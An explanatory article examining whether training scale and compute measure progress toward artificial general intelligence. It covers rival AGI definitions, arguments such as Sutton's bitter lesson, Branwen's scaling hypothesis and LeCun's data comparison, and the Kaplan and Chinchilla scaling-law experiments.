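# Scale as a measure of progress toward artificial general intelligence

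## What scale means and what it is supposed to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People disagree about whether any such system exists yet. Scale means the quantity of parameters, training data or computation that goes into an AI model. Since 2019, developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have increased these quantities by factors of thousands. Over the same years, the models went from writing rudimentary paragraphs to writing working software. Many developers, investors and forecasters therefore treat scale as a sign of how close AGI is, above all the scale of computation ("compute" for short).

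Treating scale as a measure of progress is fairly new. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that before the 2020s most researchers looked to new designs for progress and thought it simplistic to expect scale alone to produce every faculty of thought. Opinion shifted with OpenAI's GPT models, each far larger and visibly better than the last.

### How a language model is trained

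A language model predicts text. Developers split a large collection of writing into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and feed it to the model a stretch at a time. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next by passing the input through layers of small connected units. Each connection has a strength, and these strengths are numbers, called parameters, that training can change. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which are random before training.

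Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions. A program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes the loss, which measures the error. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. If that probability was 50%, the loss on the token is about 0.7; if it was 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The program then works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts it slightly that way. After enough tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next token.

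This first and broadest stage is pretraining. Several further stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into something people can use. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the program adjusts the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely.

Running a trained model also takes computation for every token it produces, which is called inference compute. This used to matter mainly as an expense. Now it also affects ability, because developers have built "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and these tend to do better on hard problems the longer they run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training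 and inference compute, rather than from larger models alone.

"Scale" now refers to several quantities that can change independently. A company can double the amount of reinforcement learning without changing the parameter count, or leave the trained model as it is and let it run ten times longer on each question. Anyone who hears that scaling continues, or that it has stopped, has to find out which quantity the speaker means.

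### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is just a computer multiplying or adding two numbers, as Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains. Training compute is the total number of such operations over the whole of training. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, is the speed of a chip.) For pretraining, a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

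training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how every parameter should change takes about twice as many, or another four.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an online forecast, estimates that a single V100, an Nvidia chip of the period, would have needed about 165 years to do this much computation.

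The rule also shows that a model's size alone does not determine its training compute. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 750 billion tokens takes the same compute as GPT-3, with well under half as many parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. The rule does not cover RL, in which the model must generate its own attempts before it can learn from them.

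Forethought gives these totals for three models in the GPT series:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67 |

Each step is a roughly seventyfold increase, and together the two steps are a 5,000-fold increase. Much of the intuition that compute measures progress rests on this short series, in which a huge jump in FLOP came with an obvious jump in ability.

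Scale kept increasing after GPT-4. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the safety report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December of that year, the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

But the later figures for single models are much less certain, because outsiders have to infer them from costs, hardware and stray remarks by executives. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and results of AI, labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) "speculative". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it estimated compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a table, but it makes the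 estimate useless as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

Algorithmic efficiency is also improving, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute than it used to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the improvement at about threefold a year, with some estimates nearer sixfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. The report cautiously estimates that the effective compute available to the field as a whole grows about tenfold a year.

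### Where AGI is supposed to lie

To measure progress toward AGI one needs some idea of where AGI is, and the leading definitions put it in different places.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic standard, based on doing paid work with little supervision, regardless of how the system works internally.

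*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, to divide cognition into ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of a total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper states that it defines human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation.

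Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than matching a well-educated person on the full set of tasks.

Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what is learnt, shows how much the choice of definition matters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for it. Under their definition, a system that stays at zero on this ability can score at most 90% overall, so it never becomes AGI. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, it might qualify if most cognitive tasks turn out not to need such memory. Under OpenAI's, the answer depends on how many jobs require someone to learn over weeks and months.

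Even OpenAI's definition of AGI varies. In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a weakly defined term". He described it as a system that works on increasingly complex problems at human level "in many fields", which is a much lower standard than most economically valuable work.

The looseness of the term AGI was evident in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, conceded at the launch briefing that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed the reporters to the AGI era. Two analysts at the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of AGI. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. Others think AGI came years earlier. Blaise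 Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, as Musser reports it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI had already arrived by 2023.

These differences are large for a compute-based measure. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, if two people date the arrival of AGI three years apart, their figures for the compute it took differ by a factor of about 64.

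*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores rival definitions against fixed criteria, including whether their authors have something to gain. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote Levels of AGI, a widely cited scheme, and they have a material interest in where their employer's systems land on it. The well-educated-adult definition scores high on another criterion because prior theory fixes its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly change them after seeing how a model did. This is a real advantage for checking a proxy, though the definition may be the wrong target.

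### Three claims about scale

People who say that scale matters for AGI may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that scale measures progress, so the resources behind a model indicate roughly how advanced it is. In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. A study by Epoch AI similarly uses a difference in training compute to estimate a difference in ability. It found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2. On that basis, the study suggests that there might be advances as drastic as those between the two older models.

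Another claim is that scale has been the main cause of past progress. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* begins, "The story of AI progress is dominated by scale". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models.

The boldest claim is that present models lack no essential ingredient and that scaling them will be enough to reach AGI. This is the scaling hypothesis. Its best-known advocates include the essayist Gwern Branwen, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton is often cited in support.

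Any one of the three can be true while another is false, but they are easy to confuse because each makes the same chart of rising compute look important.

If growing budgets paid for both chips and researchers, but the researchers' ideas produced most of the gains in ability, compute would rise along with ability without being the main cause. It would then be a decent measure of progress, but only as long as the money kept going to both.

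Scale could be the main driver of progress so far and still not be enough for AGI, if compute caused most of the gains but lasting memory requires a different design. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues fit this possibility. The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while memory storage remained at zero. But the scores do not establish it, because the two models differ in much besides compute, and a zero in 2025 is weak evidence of how a later, larger model would score.

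Finally, even if the scaling hypothesis is true and enough compute would turn present methods into AGI, a FLOP count would not show how far away AGI is. Nobody could tell from the hypothesis alone whether "enough" is 10²⁷ FLOP or 10³⁵. Ability might also increase unevenly, with little visible change for a long time and then a great deal at once.

### When a proxy is sound

People use compute as a proxy for progress toward general intelligence because it is easier to measure. Researchers are still working out how to test for general intelligence directly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), another Google DeepMind proposal, offers a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities to test, because it remains unclear how far current systems are from matching people.

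A parent with no ear for music might judge whether a child's piano playing is improving by counting her hours of practice. This method has some merit, because children who practise more generally play better and anyone can count hours, but it can mislead the parent in three ways.

A child learning an instrument may improve without practising any longer because a new teacher has corrected her fingering. Practice time would then miss her improvement. Similarly, more efficient algorithms can improve an AI model's performance without more compute. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, then after four years a model can match an older one with about an eightieth of the FLOP.

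She could also practice for more hours without playing any better, because she keeps running through the same easy piece. The proxy has then increased without any improvement in the target. The equivalent would be a training run that costs ten times as much as the last and produces a model no better at anything people wanted from it.

The remaining failure is harder to spot because the measure closely tracks something, but not the thing it is supposed to show. The child practises three examination pieces, her marks rise steadily with her hours, and her parent concludes that she is becoming a musician. Yet she cannot play an unfamiliar score. Her hours tracked her skill at the three pieces rather than the general musical ability her parent cared about. The corresponding worry about compute is that it very closely tracks loss or benchmark scores, and that general intelligence is something else.

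No proxy passes all three tests perfectly, and how much error is tolerable depends on the use. A rough relation between compute and ability may be enough to rank models that one company trained in one year by similar methods. A forecast that AGI will arrive when compute reaches a certain figure requires the relation to hold well outside the range in which anyone has checked it, and the forecaster also has to say which definition of AGI they mean.

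Like the practice hours, compute is an input. In the essay from Forethought, Ord grants that quadrupling the infrastructure every year is an amazing feat of logistics, but he counts it as a cost. Genewein and colleagues likewise separate the question of how much compute will be available, which they consider fairly tractable, from the question of how that compute will translate into capabilities, which they consider hard. A count of FLOP bears only on the first question. It can stand in for an answer to the second if the rate at which compute translates into ability is known and steady, or at least changes predictably.

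Joscha Bach, who took up the cause of AGI before it was fashionable, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. If he is right, present models' need for ever more data and compute is evidence that they are still a long way from AGI.

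## The arguments in principle for and against scaling

Bach's objection depends on a view of what intelligence is, so no measurement of today's models could settle it. Much of the dispute about scaling is similar. People reason from the history of the field, the nature of prediction or a mathematical proof, and conclude that bigger models must become generally intelligent, or that they never can.

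### The bitter lesson

Discussions of scaling usually start with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more and more computation to two general methods, search and learning. Sutton concluded that, because computation keeps getting cheaper, general methods that exploit it eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin.

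His first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible sequences of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract by doing far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation.

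More compute does not always produce more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each player, means examining about 3 quadrillion lines of play. A computer a thousand times faster would see not quite two moves further. The 1997 program used alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line as soon as it is provably no better than one already examined. In the best case, this cuts the 3 quadrillion lines to about 100 million, a reduction that saves as much time as running the full search on a computer more than 20 million times faster.

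This does not refute Sutton, because pruning is a general method that improves with faster machines. But how much more compute improved chess play depended on the method, which someone had to invent. Some human insight also remains in later systems. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, applying the same small filter all over an image.

"The Bitter Lesson" also compares approaches with one another, and the best approach to a problem may still fall short of AGI. Chess programs, for example, became superhuman at chess without gaining other abilities. Using the lesson to argue that scaling will lead to AGI also requires assuming that today's language models are the sort of general method Sutton had in mind, and Sutton denies that they are.

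Sutton explained why in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Language models, he argued, imitate what people write, while intelligence, as he understands it, means learning from experience which actions achieve a goal. A model that predicts what a person would say next has no such goal and never finds out whether what it said was right. He granted that these models use enormous amounts of computation, but he said they also use enormous amounts of human knowledge, which will run short. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That would be another example of the bitter lesson, with language models as the method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

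Go provides a precedent for learning without human data. The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it after learning from self-play alone. But a game of Go has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Running a school or nursing a patient has no result that clear, and a computer can't practice either task millions of times.

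Sutton's description also fits current models less well than it fitted GPT-3. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial RL tasks, have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. A model rewarded for solving a problem learns from consequences during training. But its parameters are frozen after release, so it still lacks the continual learning from experience that Sutton wants. He objects to how developers use compute, not to their using it.

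### What perfect prediction would require

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), written after GPT-3 appeared, argues that language models in particular will reach general intelligence through scaling. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and how objects and other people behave. A model in training first learns whatever is easiest to predict, and its remaining errors then come increasingly from passages that only someone who understood these things could predict. On this argument, a model whose error keeps falling must eventually acquire that understanding.

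Branwen describes what a language model learns as its prediction error falls, measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. An untrained model has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words lowers it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the output passes for human writing for a few sentences at a time. He writes that people can get close to 0.7.

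The later improvements are tiny. Always matching "he" and "she" to the right name, instead of guessing, reduces a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone who was alive ten sentences ago should not now be dead reduces it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen infers that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable. This is a problem for measuring progress by average error, because the gains in understanding that people would consider largest barely change it.

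Branwen argues that scale pushes models to reason instead of memorizing. A small model with little data memorizes because storing examples is easier than finding the rule behind them. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 81 million ways to add two four-digit ones, while the rule for carrying digits stays the same length. With enough varied data, the table of examples becomes unwieldy and the rule predicts better. From this he arrives at the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all that data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, though each part can then be scaled.

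Branwen calls the argument logically impeccable but says that it never convinced him. He thought that training might require more text than exists, that models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or that abstract thought might need a different architecture. He changed his mind when GPT-3 worked.

He was right to want evidence, because the argument applies at the limit, where prediction is as good as it can be, and leaves open how a model gets there. Learning a million more facts about minor footballers might lower a model's average error as much as a real advance in reasoning. The lowest achievable error is also uncertain. In a 1951 experiment, Claude Shannon had people guess upcoming letters and put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Branwen estimated that models were still more than 0.4 bits short of his human figure of 0.7. That places them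 above 1.1, possibly already inside Shannon's range, though nobody thought they had human-level understanding.

### Whether more becomes different

*From AGI to ASI* discusses whether sufficient gains in quantity lead to leaps in quality, but the discussion concerns the step from AGI to superintelligence, not the step to AGI. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. It would be hard to deny that this was a step change, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. That seems right, but the argument assumes AGI has already been achieved, and if a model cannot learn from last week's mistakes, a million copies of it will all have the same defect.

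The same researchers are more skeptical about AGI itself. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is not enough to reach it, even with post-training and extra computation at the time of use. The missing capabilities they name include near-unlimited context, continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive settings, but they class these as evolutions of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures. Much of the disagreement about whether scaling is sufficient may be about how to classify such additions. If a developer adds continual learning to a very large transformer (the standard design for language models) and the result is AGI, one side will say that scaling worked and the other that it needed a new idea.

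The idea that quantity turns into quality has a respectable history in physics, where the slogan is "more is different". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains what physicists mean by it. With enough molecules in a pipe, an engineer can stop tracking each one and describe the flow with a few quantities such as mass and pressure. Something new has emerged because this much shorter description is enough. A sudden jump in a model's test score does not count as emergence unless a similar simplification has also taken place inside the model.

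Krakauer and colleagues then separate capability from intelligence. A calculator performs many functions efficiently, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can carry the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics to sound. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and a growing stock of separate skills as only "more with more". They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models, and cite Anthropic researchers who found that faithfully describing even simple responses seemed to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

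How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's economic definition, a large enough assembly of calculators would qualify if it did the work. The title of *Emergence is Overrated: AGI as an Archipelago of Experts* (2026) describes roughly that kind of system. If human expertise is also largely a store of specialized routines, "more with more" describes people as well. But if Krakauer and his co-authors are right about what intelligence is, or if François Chollet is right to define it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, then a rising FLOP count on its own measures only how much compute was used, while intelligence depends on how little would have been enough.

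### LeCun's sum

Yann LeCun thinks text contains too little information, unlike Branwen, who finds the whole world implicit in it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs a company building an alternative to language models. His best-known argument compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a young child sees. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news report, gives his figures. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes (TB) at three bytes each. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of nearly 100 TB. LeCun concludes, in an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

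The multiplication is roughly right. Sixteen thousand hours is 57.6 million seconds. At 2 megabytes a second, that comes to 115 TB, about twice the size of the text. If the text is 30 trillion tokens, the upper figure in IT之家, it comes to 90 TB and the two are nearly equal.

The figures in this comparison have changed considerably, however. In a 2023 post quoted in Business Today's *Humans get a lot smarter than that*, LeCun said a two-year-old had seen 30 times as much data as a language model reads. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives a version in which a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much. In LeCun's February 2026 speech in India, covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, the child and the model took in about the same amount.

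| Version of the sum | Child's age | Vision | Text | Vision relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today | 2 | 600 TB | 20 TB | 30 times |
| Le | 4 | 1,000 TB | 10 to 20 TB | 50 times (as stated) |
| Kiến Thức | 4 | nearly 100 TB | 60 TB | under 2 times |
| Hindustan Times | 4 | 100 TB | 100 TB | equal |

The ratio has fallen from 50 to between 1 and 2, partly because models are now trained on more text, but mostly because older versions of the argument assumed ten bytes a second for each optic nerve fiber. The newer figure of 2 megabytes a second over 2 million fibers works out to only one byte a second per fiber. The conclusion has not changed, which suggests that it never depended much on the ratio.

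The byte count could not have shown much anyway, because bytes measure storage rather than information. A plain text file uses 8 bits per character, but by Branwen's figure a human reader needs only 0.7 bits to predict each one, so more than nine-tenths of the file is redundant. Visual data is surely more redundant still, since an hour of looking at the same wall adds many bytes but little new information. LeCun accepts this but argues, as Le records it, that redundancy is what a system needs to learn the structure of the world without labels. That may be true, but it is a claim about the kind of data, and it would be just as true if the child had seen a tenth as much.

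Other ways of counting give very different answers. Frank (2023) put a soft upper bound of about 60 million words on the speech that a five-year-old has heard. Twenty trillion tokens are roughly 15 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. A child therefore learns from far less data than a model when the data is counted in words, but not when it is counted in bytes of visual input. Critics cite the popular claim that children learn from less data than models do as proof that models lack something important. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) questions that claim with a calculation much like LeCun's, so the same kind of arithmetic has been used on both sides of the debate.

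People blind from birth receive none of those 100 TB, yet they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, so human intelligence doesn't require visual bandwidth. They still have touch, hearing and movement, and a defender of LeCun can reasonably say that acting in a physical world was always the point. That argument would be better without the 100 TB figure.

Comparing what a four-year-old has seen with what a language model has read would show at most that text is insufficient. Developers can also scale up training on video, and many frontier models already take in images and sound. To argue that this would fail too, LeCun needs a separate premise, which The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* sets out. He holds that most of what happens in a video is unpredictable in detail, so a model that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. His alternative,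 JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the scene and ignores the rest. If he is right that pixel-by-pixel prediction can never teach a system how the physical world works, scaling up present methods will fail on that part of intelligence. This is a testable engineering claim that doesn't depend on how much a four-year-old has seen.

### Correlation and understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe "Scale is all you need" as a new mantra of the field. They also report others' argument against it, that training on text teaches a model the form of language without the meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

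Mitchell and Krakauer's more damaging point is that a test that reveals understanding in a person might not reveal it in a model. The language model BERT scored close to human level on a test that gives an argument and asks which of two statements fits it. The researchers who reported that score also found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove this cue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for models trained on trillions of words, any test may contain correlations too subtle for people to notice.

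BERT is a small, old model, and some later achievements are much harder to explain this way. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model can't get a false proof past the checker by exploiting a cue such as the word "not". This answers the worry for mathematics, but it remains wherever the only evidence is a score on a fixed set of questions.

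Mitchell and Krakauer left open whether scaling could succeed. Larger models might form better concepts, or a vast system of correlations might do everything that understanding does, in which case it would be odd to keep calling the correlations spurious. The second possibility would be enough for someone who defines AGI by the work a system can do.

Kriuk (2026), in the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts what scaling has achieved but denies that it amounts to generality. He argues that scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". In his view, any path to AGI must produce systems that cover many tasks, adapt to new tasks without human help, and change their own structure to suit a problem. He calls scale "triumphant" on the first requirement. He sees partial progress on the second, since people still choose the prompts, the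 fine-tuning settings and the documents to retrieve. He sees almost none on the third, since a transformer with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when the problem suits a decision tree.

The last requirement looks too strong, because a person given the same problem does not become a decision tree either. She draws one or writes a program that builds one, and a language model can write that program too. The second requirement is more plausible, but Kriuk counts even the choice of a prompt as human tuning, and by that standard an employee who needs instructions is not adapting on her own. The suspicion remains that a model covers many tasks because its training covered them, and checking this would require tasks from outside the training.

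### A proof that it cannot be done

All the objections so far allow that more scale might help. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to prove that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic resources would be enough.

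One argument against scaling concerns an imagined engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in various situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She must find a program of limited length that matches human behavior better than chance, by a margin that is not negligible. The proof shows that a fast, reliable method for this task would also yield a fast method for NP-hard problems. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, the engineer has no fast, reliable method either.

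If the theorem applied to real AI development, it would refute the scaling hypothesis, because it covers any hardware anyone could build. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argued that it does not apply, because the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Human behavior is a highly structured source of examples, so learning from it may be feasible even if learning from arbitrary sources is not. Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof: defining "human-like" precisely, and accounting for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which make some patterns much easier for them to learn than others.

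Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that extra compute does little for NP-hard problems, which people often solve with good heuristics and approximations. A simpler reason for doubt is that language models already continue human text far better than chance. Either this doesn't count as human-like behavior under the theorem's definition, or engineers don't face the theorem's hard cases.

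### Sufficiency, speed and cost

LeCun has made both a stronger and a weaker case against language models as a route to AGI. In February 2026, Hindustan Times reported him as saying that they are a dead end on the path to AGI. In June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that building better ones could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". The first claim rules out reaching AGI by scaling language models at any budget, while the second leaves open that scaling might work and objects only to the expense and the time.

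Several of the other arguments also concern the resources or time that progress requires, even when they are used to support other conclusions. The bitter lesson is advice about which methods to back while computation gets cheaper. Comparisons between children and models concern how much data a learner needs. Kriuk complains that a frontier model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people to build and operate than a narrow model did in 2016. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an opinion piece in the Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda looks past AGI to what intelligence can achieve. He expects it to help most where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics, and much less with cancer, where experiments on living systems take years. That view is compatible with AGI arriving next year.

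Only a few of these arguments, if sound, would settle whether scaling is sufficient for artificial general intelligence. Branwen's would show that it is, provided that the error kept falling to a level that nobody can identify. The intractability proof and LeCun's claim about predicting video would show that it is not. The proof probably does not apply, and LeCun's claim is the more serious objection. Sutton's later view is only partly an argument against sufficiency, because it counts against imitation, and developers have already begun to scale something other than imitation. Krakauer's and Kriuk's objections count against sufficiency only for people who share their definitions.

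Scaling could be insufficient in practice if it requires more compute than anyone can supply. Branwen worried that models might need scaling by 100 orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues think a few more orders of magnitude are possible in principle over the coming years, and they cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, three more orders of magnitude would take three years, while a hundred would take a century of growth that no planet could supply. The actual requirement lies between those figures and depends on how quickly error falls as compute rises, which researchers can measure.

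## Experiments on scale and prediction error

Researchers measure how fast error falls with scale by training many small models. They fix a recipe, meaning the design of the network, the source of the text and the training method, and vary the number of parameters and training tokens. They record each model's loss when it predicts text it has not seen, then fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results.

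These experiments give unusually direct evidence that scale causes improvement. Two released models usually differ in design, data and post-training as well as compute, so nobody can be sure which difference made one better. In a scaling experiment the recipe stays the same, so a fall in loss must come from the extra parameters or text. Developers also use the results from small models to decide how large a frontier model should be, because they can rarely afford to train one twice.

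The fitted curve is usually a power law, in which every doubling of the input multiplies the loss by the same factor. If that factor is 0.95, a loss of 4 falls to 3.8 after one doubling and to about 2.4 after ten. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend well beyond the models anyone has trained.

### Kaplan's case for bigger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment, published as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They left the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of the parameter counts because the curves looked cleaner without them.

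Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as there was enough of the other two. Doubling the parameters reduced loss by about 5%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

The most influential result concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text, since the same compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about five times as large and train it on only about twice as much text.

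Developers followed this rule, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as GPT-3 to it. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens for each of its 175 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) were larger but trained on no more text than GPT-3.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that the large language models of the time were much too large for their compute budgets.

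"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. One method fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each, with fewer tokens for the larger models. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of the text and the largest reached the compute limit before they had learned much. The best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. These results suggest that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for roughly ten times as many of each.

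By this rule, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. To test the prediction, the team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

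The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, and it involved only one pair of models. But the prediction was correct for a run far larger than those used to fit the curve.

The two models used the same compute, but the one with fewer parameters was clearly better. Measuring progress by parameter count would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

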